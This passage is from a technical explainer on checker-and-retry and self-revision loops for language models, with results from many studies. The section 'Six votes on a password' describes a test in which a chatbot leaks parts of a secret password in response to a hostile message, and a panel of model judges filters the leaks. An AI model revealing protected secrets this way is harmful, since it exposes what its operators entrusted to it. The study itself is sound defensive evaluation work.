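| 5 | 1.28 | 0.05% | 5.2% of answers | 5.2% |

If the program is limited to one attempt and always returns its last draft, the check has no effect. With a limit of three, the two policies give nearly the same result, because hardly any requests fail the check every time. The policies differ more on a harder task. If only 10% of drafts were good, all three attempts would fail the check 40% of the time, and returning the last draft would raise the share of bad answers from 63% to 78%.

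Returning nothing also means losing the good drafts that the checker rejects. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined a programming agent's attempts to fix real software faults, with a language model judging the fixes. With one attempt per fault, discarding every fix that the judge scored below 0.5 lowered the share of faults solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. This measure counts a wrong fix and a missing fix as equally bad, so a developer who would much rather have no fix than a wrong one might still want the filter. By the same measure, it was best to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two and a stricter one with four or more.

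A high retry limit adds fewer attempts than it appears to, because the loop stops at the first draft that passes. In an example by Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps and the loop may try each step 12 times, so the worst case is 1,200 attempts. If the checker rejects half of all attempts, the average is under 200. Iyengar proves that drawing several drafts and choosing at random among those that pass gives the same error rate as stopping at the first pass. In a simulation built from measured results on competition programming problems, stopping early cut spending by 5 to 25% with about the same success.

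Counting drafts understates the computation that difficult requests need. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that incorrect drafts were longer than correct ones in every workload it tested, and that inputs with low pass rates led to longer drafts. If many requests share one budget, the order of the retries also matters. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compared two strategies on 1,319 school mathematics problems, with a perfect checker and an average budget of one attempt per problem. Retrying each problem until an answer passed solved only 33.6% of them, because hard problems used up the budget, while moving on after failures solved 81.3%. With three attempts per problem, the gap almost disappeared. When the checker was imperfect, false acceptances helped the persistent strategy at intermediate budgets by ending its work on hard problems sooner.

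Long tasks require a much lower rate of false acceptances. If 5.2% of accepted results at each step are wrong, a ten-step task comes out free of errors only 59% of the time. To keep the chance of any error below 5% over 100 steps, the rate per step must be below about 0.05%, according to the condition that Liu and colleagues derive. Raising the attempt limit can't achieve that, so the developer needs a better generator, a better checker or some way to repair errors later.

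### Six votes on a password

Watts and Sokol tried to lower the error rate by having several judges vote on each draft. They tested a customer-service chatbot, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, that had an employee password and instructions not to reveal any part of it. In a sample of 50 answers to a hostile message, 11 revealed something about the password. Six judges, also running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, each reasoned about the message and the answer before giving a verdict. If four or more rejected the answer, the chatbot wrote a new one from scratch.

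An answer therefore passes if at most three of the six judges disapprove. If each judge approves it with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

$$P(q)=\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{6}{i}(1-q)^i q^{6-i},$$

where $i$ is the number of disapprovals. For an unsafe answer with $q=0.184$ this is 8.0%, and for a safe one with $q=0.953$ it is over 99.9%. Using these values for $a$ and $b$ in the retry formula gives a predicted error rate of 2.2%.

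The 2024 paper swaps approval and disapproval in its binomial formula, although its 2.2% prediction matches the version above. In a workshop version published in September 2026, Watts and Sokol corrected the formula to count approvals but also restated the rule as requiring at least four. A three-three tie would then fail, and the predicted error rate would be about 0.35%. The published predictions fit only the original rule.

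Watts and Sokol calculated the 2.2% figure as if the judges approved every unsafe answer equally often. But the leaks that are hardest to spot are the most likely to get through. They therefore made another prediction using the approval rate of each of the 50 sample answers over 50 checks, and got 4.2%.

They then ran the loop until it had accepted 1,000 answers, which took 1,137 drafts. Of the accepted answers, 32 were unsafe (3.2%, 95% confidence interval 2.3% to 4.5%). The panel rejected only one safe answer. With six checks per draft, the loop cost about 10.8 times as much as an unchecked chatbot.

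The result lies between the two predictions, but this is partly luck, because two discrepancies partly cancelled out. The run's counts imply that 168 of the 1,137 drafts were unsafe, or 14.8% rather than 22%. The panel accepted 32 of those 168, or 19%, more than twice the 8% in the simpler calculation. If 22% of the drafts had been unsafe and the panel had still accepted 19% of them, about 5.1% of the accepted answers would have leaked something.

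The 2026 version adds a test on a single algebra problem. GPT-4o-mini nearly always solved it, but answered incorrectly in 62 of 100 trials after a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer. With six judges, also GPT-4o-mini, the loop generated 2,405 drafts to get 1,000 accepted answers. Of these, 15.6% were wrong, close to the method's predictions of 15.5% and 17.2%. The error rate was still this high with six judges because wrong drafts were common and the judges approved only 73% of the correct ones.

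Watts and Sokol also extrapolated to much larger panels. On the password task, they estimated that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as an unchecked answer if all unsafe answers were equally detectable, and about 160 times as much when they used the separate approval rates. Neither estimate shows that such a rate is achievable, because they had only 11 unsafe answers to work from.

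Adding judges makes the verdict on a given draft more consistent, but it filters out an unsafe draft only if the average judge disapproves of that draft often enough. Suppose one draft in 1,000 hints at the password so subtly that the judges approve it as readily as a safe answer. However many judges voted, roughly one accepted answer in 800 would leak the password. A sample of 50 drafts would contain no such draft 95% of the time, and seeing none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only that they make up more than about 6% of the chatbot's output.

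In the 2026 version, Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially as computation increases, if the draft with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is enormous. They present their experiments as a proof of concept and advise anyone with a high-stakes application to measure the failure rate directly.

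### Incomplete tests for computer code

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how incomplete tests limit what resampling can achieve. They had models write short programs for two standard problem sets, HumanEval and MBPP, and used the sets' original tests as the checker. They then ran a much larger collection of tests to find which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

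False acceptances like this one capped accuracy no matter how many retries were allowed, as the retry formula predicts. The cap was lower for weaker models because more of their accepted programs were wrong. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of retries would have let those models match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

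Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the attempt limit. The limit has no effect on this share in the formula because the formula describes one request with a fixed $p$. A set of problems, however, mixes easy ones with hard ones. The easy problems pass within the first few attempts, so later attempts go almost entirely to the hard ones, where most drafts are bad and an accepted draft is more likely to be wrong.

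An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Half of the requests are easy, and 95% of their drafts are good. The other half are hard, and 10% of their drafts are good. The checker has the same error rates as the password judge. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and no answer scores zero.

| Attempt limit | Requests with an accepted draft | Bad among accepted | Average score per request |
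|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 14.9% | +0.15 |
| 2 | 72% | 20.6% | −0.02 |
| 3 | 80% | 24.3% | −0.17 |
| None | 100% | 32.2% | −0.61 |

The error rate stays at 1% for easy requests and 63% for hard ones. The overall rate more than doubles because the loop answers more of the hard requests. With these penalties, whoever runs the loop would do best to stop after one attempt, even if further drafts were free.

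Stroebl and colleagues scored real programs in the same way. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The best limit was often below ten at other penalties too, but it could be much higher when the penalty was low, mainly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to attempt the task.

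Those figures describe models that are now out of date, and Iyengar's 2026 reanalysis of the same programs also stops at GPT-4o. But the reanalysis shows that the checker's error rates depend on the generator. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which a fixed set of tests is more likely to miss.

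This is compatible with the finding that weaker models do worse, because the two papers measure different things. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, which is $a$ in the formula, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and take invented success rates of 10% for a weak model and 90% for a strong one. If $a$ is 1.5% for the weak model, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If $a$ is 31% for the strong model, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong, because it writes so few wrong programs. A developer who switches to a better generator should still measure the checker again, since the false acceptance rate measured with the old generator may be far too low.

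More attempts can keep helping for much longer when the tests are good. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests, a set of competition problems, against the public tests that come with each problem. The tests rarely accepted a wrong program. The share of problems solved rose from 2.9% with a budget of 4 units per problem to 15.3% with 256 units, where one draft from a small model uses about one unit.

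Uneven difficulty also limits what retries can achieve, even if the checker makes no mistakes. Llama-3-8B solved problems from a mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. They did so for only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Newer models are uneven too. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, carry out long chains of arithmetic, its error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another.

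### Exact checkers

If the checker never accepts a bad draft ($a=0$), every accepted draft meets the requirement as written, however rarely the generator succeeds. The loop needs $1/(pb)$ drafts on average, so a generator that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about 1,000 drafts, or more if the checker also rejects some good ones. With an attempt limit, the loop may return nothing.

Zhao and colleagues tested this formula on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model made a mistake on about 4.9% of steps. A program checked the result after each block of steps and made the model redo the block if it was wrong. For blocks of four steps, the formula predicted an average of 1.22 attempts per block, and the model needed 1.21. For a single block of 16, it predicted 2.23, and the model needed 2.08. The formula predicted the averages well even though the errors weren't evenly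 spread.

In mathematics, a program that compares the final answer with a reference comes close to this ideal if only the answer matters, but it does not check the reasoning. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people read solutions with correct final answers and found skipped steps, unjustified assumptions, misapplied theorems and arithmetic errors that did not change the answer. One model assumed three values of an unknown function and reached the correct answer from them.

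Sampling more drafts did not solve this problem. Accuracy rose both by the automatic check and by human reading, but a gap between the two remained. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of correct answers on harder problems, and were more common for general models than for models specialised in mathematics. On competition problems, even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math had a lower rate of flawed solutions than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, mainly because Llama skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Wang and colleagues did not test newer models that reason at length before answering, so the gap may be different today.

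A formal proof checker closes this gap. The model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. This is the most favourable case for resampling, since Stroebl and colleagues' cap no longer applies and a weak model can in principle match a strong one by trying often enough.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the original claim. Suppose someone asks for a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the translation into Lean leaves out the condition that the two numbers are prime. The statement is then trivial, and the checker will correctly accept a one-line proof of it.

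Retrying makes mistranslation a bigger problem if the model translates the question into a new formal statement on every attempt. In a hypothetical case, 90% of translations are faithful, and the model proves 5% of them. The other 10% state an easier theorem, and the model proves 80% of them. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker would accept 45 proofs of the intended theorem and 80 of an easier one, so 64% of the accepted proofs would be useless. It is safer to translate the question once, have a person compare the formal statement with the original, and retry only the proof.

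## Revising a draft from a report of its violations

Unlike resampling, revision starts from the failed draft, so the generator can change only the faults. But it can also break something that was right, as when the second heater notice lost its safety warning.

### What the generator receives

The least informative report on a draft states only that it failed, but a program can often give much more detail. When Jiang and colleagues asked models for texts of an exact length, the report gave the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or cut, and any missing required words.

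The revision prompt can also include all earlier drafts and reports. This lets the model avoid repeating a failed attempt, but the prompt grows with every round. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, and 19 of those runs filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

Adding material to the prompt can make revision worse. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a model revised 357 short programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained supporting material written by another model, the revising model broke 100.

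### The balance of repair and damage

Suppose a share $p$ of drafts are right and the model revises all of them. Let $h$ be the share of right drafts that the revision breaks and $r$ the share of wrong drafts that it fixes. The share of right drafts afterwards is

$$p' = p(1-h) + (1-p)r.$$

If $p=0.8$, $r=0.2$ and $h=0.1$, then 800 of 1,000 drafts are right before revision. Revision breaks 80 of these and fixes 40 of the 200 wrong ones, leaving 760 right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, even though the model fixes wrong drafts at twice the rate at which it breaks right ones.

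Revision raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{r}{h} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) propose using this inequality to decide whether to revise. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4, so the model should not revise its drafts. If only half the drafts had been right, the right side would be 1, and the same revision would have raised accuracy from 50% to 55%.

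The condition is harder to meet when the generator is better. The next table shows the repair rate at which revision fixes as many drafts as it makes wrong, assuming it makes 5% of correct drafts wrong.

| Right before revision | $p/(1-p)$ | Repair rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 75% | 3 | 15% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |

Reitich points out that at 95% accuracy, no repair rate can make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

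The two rates depend on the procedure and the tasks as well as the model, so a developer can't look them up for a model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading each other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

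A loop with a checker normally revises only the drafts that the checker rejects. As in the resampling formulas, let $a$ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong draft and $b$ the chance that it accepts a right one. If the repair and damage rates are the same for rejected drafts as for all drafts, one round of revision gives

$$p' = p\,[1-(1-b)h] + (1-p)(1-a)r.$$

With $p=0.8$, $r=0.2$ and $h=0.1$ as before, the result depends on which drafts the checker sends back:

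| Drafts that the model revises | Right after one revision |
|---|---|
| All of them | 76.0% |
| Those rejected at the typical error rates for judges of feedback on students' programs | 80.7% |
| Those rejected at the password judge's error rates | 82.9% |
| Only the wrong ones (perfect checker) | 84.0% |

Even the weak judge in the second row turns a loss into a gain, because it leaves nearly all the right drafts unchanged. The gain is small because most of the wrong drafts also go unrevised.

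*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the basic balance to many rounds in which the model revises every draft. If the rates stay constant, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t = p_\infty + (1-h-r)^t(p_0-p_\infty), \qquad p_\infty=\frac{r}{r+h}.$$

In the example, accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, then 73.2%, then 71.2%, and approaches 66.7%. This limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a generator with the same two rates that started below 66.7% would rise towards it.

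### Revision without outside help

The models of 2023 often lost accuracy when they revised their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were:

| Model | First answer | After one revision | After two |
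|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 got nine of 200 problems wrong at first and 17 wrong after one revision. Reitich calculates that the revision must have made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong, depending on how many of the nine errors it fixed. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. That procedure never revises a right answer, so GPT-4 must have fixed four of the nine errors.

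Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier gains came from poor initial prompts. Madaan and colleagues had reported large improvements on the task of writing a sentence with many given concepts, but the critique prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues repeated the task with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the first prompt stated the requirements properly, the first answer scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. A developer should therefore put all the requirements in the original request before adding a revision loop.

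Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected step-by-step solutions to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and people marked the first wrong step in most of them. The best model, GPT-4, located the mistake or recognised that there was none in only 52.9% of cases, although people without special training almost always agreed with one another. When the researchers told models where the mistake was, revision fixed many wrong answers and damaged few right ones.

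The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* similarly found no earlier work in which a model prompted to criticise itself succeeded in correcting its mistakes on general tasks. Revision worked when the model received reliable outside feedback, when errors were unusually easy to check, or after large-scale training for self-correction.

That training has since become common. It is difficult to do by having a model imitate example corrections, partly because the mistakes in the examples differ from the model's own. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 method called SCoRe, which instead used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The paper's own method trains the model to prefer flagging and correcting a wrong step in a solution over continuing from it.

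On MATH, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 55.7% to 59.1% but that of the newer Qwen3-8B only from 72.9% to 73.7%. The paper suggests that newer models already correct themselves more often while they work, which leaves less to gain from revising afterwards. Revision also becomes riskier, because more of the first answers are right and could be changed to wrong ones.

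Recent measurements fit this pattern. Liu and Meng tested models on mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. Revision raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and made no difference for o4-mini. GPT-5 and several others lost accuracy. The models that avoided a loss were those that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones per round.

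Liu and Meng then told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything. The damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A single round at a 2% damage rate can lower the score by at most two points, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The new prompt didn't make the model much better at repairing errors.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured one round of unaided revision in 29 open models. It lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Four of the results show how the balance works:

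| Model and task | Right at first | Damage rate | Repair rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 points |

The two Llama models had the same repair rate, and the smaller one did over three times as much damage. It still gained 25.5 points because so few of its first answers were right.

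That low starting score is suspicious, however. The same version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.2% on GSM8K in the 2026 paper on step-level training, so the prompt or the answer format probably caused many of the wrong first answers in Zhang's test. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that this problem is common in small and medium-sized models. Most of the apparent effects of self-correction came from changes in the answer's format, which determined whether the scoring program could read the answer. For capable models, changes in content had almost no net effect.

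The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang asked 11 models to revise the same BoolQ answers under five different instructions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. When the instruction pressed the models harder to change their answers, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected.

Zhang also trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. On the causal questions, revision would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier lost the whole gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

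### When the report identifies the faults

Models revise much better when they are told what to fix. For *RefineBench* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues gave 34 models 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other subjects. GPT-4.1 judged each answer against a checklist that the model didn't see, with an average of 9.9 items. The model then revised its answer up to four times, either with no report or with a list of the items it had failed. The table gives the share of answers that met every item.

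| Model | First answer | Revised without a report | Revised with the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The contrast makes models look worse at finding their own faults than they are, because without a report they also had to guess the requirements. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without saying which items it had failed, its score rose to 75.8%. So most of the improvement came from knowing the requirements, and knowing which ones it had failed added another 19 points.

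The highest scores may also overstate how well the models revise. GPT-4.1 both reported the failed items and decided whether the revision had fixed them, so a model could succeed by passing GPT-4.1's check without giving a better answer. Most of the checklists were written from reference answers, so a failed item could reveal part of the solution.

When Lee and colleagues gave models a report on only half of the checklist, the models fixed the items in the report but made little progress on the others. A model revising from a report mostly fixes what the report lists, so faults that the checker misses are likely to remain.

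The formula for repeated revision also requires constant rates, and DeepSeek-R1's were not constant. The model got wrong about 6% of what it had previously got right in its first unaided revision, and about 43% in its second. After the first answer, its written reasoning became much shorter, and the model mostly checked whether the existing answer was consistent instead of looking for another approach.

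Feedback on a specific flaw helps smaller models most. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared how a large and a small model improved flawed responses with and without feedback on the flaw. Some flaws were planted and others came from naturally occurring data.

| Model and type of flaw | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted | 86.3% | 95.6% |
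| Small model, planted | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, natural | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, natural | 26% | 53% |

Even very good feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will fix its answer. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the exact-length tests) gave models up to ten attempts at difficult questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared it with the correct one and explained the mistake, and a filter removed the correct answer from the explanation. The models revised only wrong answers, so they couldn't lose accuracy by spoiling correct ones.

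Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points below the accuracy the researchers estimated they would reach if they used all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong choices, although they should have been able to eliminate wrong answers easily.

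Better feedback still helped a lot. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But *Feedback Friction* attributes most of the remaining errors to the models' failure to use good feedback. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, such failures accounted for 62.8% to 100% of the unsolved questions, depending on the test. Another model categorized the errors, and people agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

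The researchers could not explain why models failed to use the feedback. Neither a model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the subject predicted the failures. Raising the temperature with each attempt helped little. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding those that had already failed worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

The feedback in these tests arrived after the model had finished its answer. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that checks mathematical steps while the model is writing and inserts a correction when it detects an error. On 2,700 easy-to-intermediate problems, it raised accuracy as follows:

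| Model | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The answers were only 6 to 7% longer, and the system needed no extra training or further model calls for checking. Mathematics suits this approach because software can check many steps as soon as the model writes them. The system misses errors in prose and other steps it can't check. The weakest model gained little even when a correction was available.

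### Nineteen models with exact reports

RefineBench and *Feedback Friction* relied on language models for their reports, so a bad report could explain some of the failures. The exact checkers in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* rule this out. Jiang and colleagues gave their 19 models up to eight revisions on three families of tasks, with 480 cases in each:

- **Exact length:** write a text with exactly the requested number of words, from 10 to 500, that contains certain words or phrases.
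- **Lexical:** use given words, in some cases at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- **Compositional:** write a set number of sentences while avoiding banned words or keeping each sentence within length limits.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
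| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

Claude Opus 5 averaged 99.0% over the three families, close behind GPT-5.6 Sol. On exact length, even the best models almost always failed at first and succeeded by revising. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in 63% of cases after two revisions and 96% after four. On lexical tasks, most models made nearly all their progress in the first few rounds.

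Larger or newer models weren't always better. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did much better on exact length than Qwen3 32B and slightly better than DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Jiang and colleagues had different models revise the same drafts to check whether some models did better only because they began with better drafts. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts of 240 texts that had to be an exact length, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Llama succeeded in 81% to 85% of cases when it revised the other models' drafts, so the gap came from the models' ability to revise.

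The researchers also measured how well each model followed requests to change a text's length. For requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20, the median revision by Qwen3 30B-A3B didn't change the word count. Qwen3 32B could cut too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it. A correct report of violations is therefore of little use to a model that consistently makes edits of the wrong size.

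Many failed runs got stuck repeating drafts. The model returned an exact copy of an earlier draft in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of lexical ones and 90.2% of compositional ones. The last three drafts were identical in about 50% to 70% of failures, depending on the family.

When a draft had to be an exact length, repetition also predicted failure. Among runs still unsolved after four revisions, the estimated odds of later success were about 95% lower if every draft so far had been a repeat than if none had, after adjusting for the draft's distance from its target and other differences. The researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B.

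One possible cause was the growing history of failed drafts in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested this by taking runs that had got stuck on an exact-length requirement and continuing each one with and without the history, keeping the current draft and its violation report in both cases.

| Effect of clearing the history | Llama 3.1 8B (83 runs) | GLM-4 9B (120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft differs from all earlier ones | +42.2 points | +49.2 points |
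| Next edit changes the length in the right direction | +32.5 points | +25.0 points |
| Run eventually succeeds | +10.8 points, to 21.7% | +5.0 points, to 8.3% |

Clearing the history often stopped the model from repeating itself, but most runs still failed. The effect varied widely in another 868 stuck runs with three other models on lexical and compositional tasks. In some combinations of model and task, clearing the history made repetition more likely. The final success rate changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth had only 11 runs.

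A program can easily detect an exact repeat and then stop, clear the history or start a new draft. These tasks are stricter about length than most real requests, since few people need a text of exactly 237 words. A limit such as the shop's 100 words allows a much wider range of lengths.

### Oscillation between requirements

Revision can also alternate between violating one requirement and violating another. For example, a generator might drop a required phrase when it shortens a text to meet a word limit, then exceed the limit again when it restores the phrase. This happened to the heater notice between its second and third drafts.

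*Repairing Language Model Pipelines by Meta Self-Refining Competing Constraints at Runtime* (Eshghie, 2025) describes a DSPy program in which GPT-4.1-nano had to summarise a technical paragraph in a post of under 100 characters that included the words "GAN", "generator" and "discriminator". The first draft was too long, the second left out a keyword and the third was too long again.

Eshghie's system, Meta Self-Refining, checks the sequence of failures for this pattern. When it finds it, it calls the model again with all the requirements and the failed attempts, and prompts it to write a single instruction that balances the requirements. In the example, the instruction was for the generator to write a post under 100 characters that included all three keywords, and the next draft passed.

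This is a single example with no control condition, so another attempt might have succeeded anyway. The new instruction did little more than state both requirements at once. A simpler remedy may be for every report to list the requirements that the draft already meets, so that the generator can preserve them.

In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, exact cycles were less common than getting stuck. Between 8% and 14% of failed runs, depending on the family, ended by cycling through the same two to four drafts. This count excludes runs that alternated between two requirements with new wording each time, so the full rate of oscillation was probably higher.

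### Keeping an edit only if it helps

A loop can prevent oscillation in its measured score by discarding every edit that doesn't improve it. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, used this rule to adapt reading passages to a target level of difficulty. Their program averages four standard readability formulas to get a school grade $g$. Each level has an acceptable band with centre $c$ and half-width $w$, and the distance from the target is

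$$D=\frac{|g-c|}{w}.$$

The model edits words, sentence structures or both. The program keeps an edit only if the new passage retains enough of the source's content and either falls within the band or has a lower $D$ than before. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries another kind of edit, for up to five rounds.

In an invented example, the band runs from grade 10 to grade 12, so $c=11$ and $w=1$. A passage at grade 14.5 has $D=3.5$. The first edit brings it to 12.8, where $D=1.8$, and the program keeps it. The second overshoots to 8.9, where $D=2.1$, so the program returns to the version at 12.8. The third reaches 11.6, inside the band, so the loop stops.

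The loop reached the target band in 92.5% to 98.8% of 240 runs, depending on the model, and needed fewer than two rounds on average. Models writing a passage from a single prompt reached it in 21.1% to 31.6% of cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the loop started from existing passages. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the loop optimises the same formulas that define success, so the result doesn't show that readers would find the passages easier or harder.

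The content check prevents the model from making a passage easier by deleting names and figures. Its score is a weighted sum of the shares of the source's names (0.45), numbers (0.35) and keywords (0.20) that the edit keeps. An edit needs a score of at least 0.72 to pass, or 0.85 in some cases. At the lower threshold, an edit could pass with every name and keyword but only a fifth of the numbers. The average score was 0.92 to 0.93, so such losses were probably not typical. The check also can't detect whether a fact has changed. As Zhou and colleagues point out, it would pass an edit that turned a 20% increase into a 20% decrease.

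The same rule works with a violation count, where the program keeps a revision only if it has fewer violations than the current draft. For the heater notice, the program would have kept draft 2, discarded draft 3 and started the next revision from draft 2. Draft 2 lost the safety warning, but the program would still have accepted that draft because it fixed three other violations. With a separate check that rejected any edit removing the warning, the generator would have tried again from draft 1.

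Discarding edits can also prevent improvements that take more than one step. For example, adding a missing warning may take a text over the word limit, even though a later edit could shorten it. The rule blocks the first edit unless the generator can make both changes at once. It also guarantees improvement only in the measured score, so if the checker wrongly accepts an error, that error can remain in every later draft.

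## Errors that the generator makes and the checker misses

A loop returns the drafts that its checker accepts, so many of the errors that reach the reader are ones the checker missed. The generator and the checker are often the same model or closely related models, so they may have shared blind spots, which are kinds of error that the generator tends to make and the checker tends to miss. A developer who measures the checker's false acceptance rate on errors from another source may therefore underestimate how often it misses the generator's errors.

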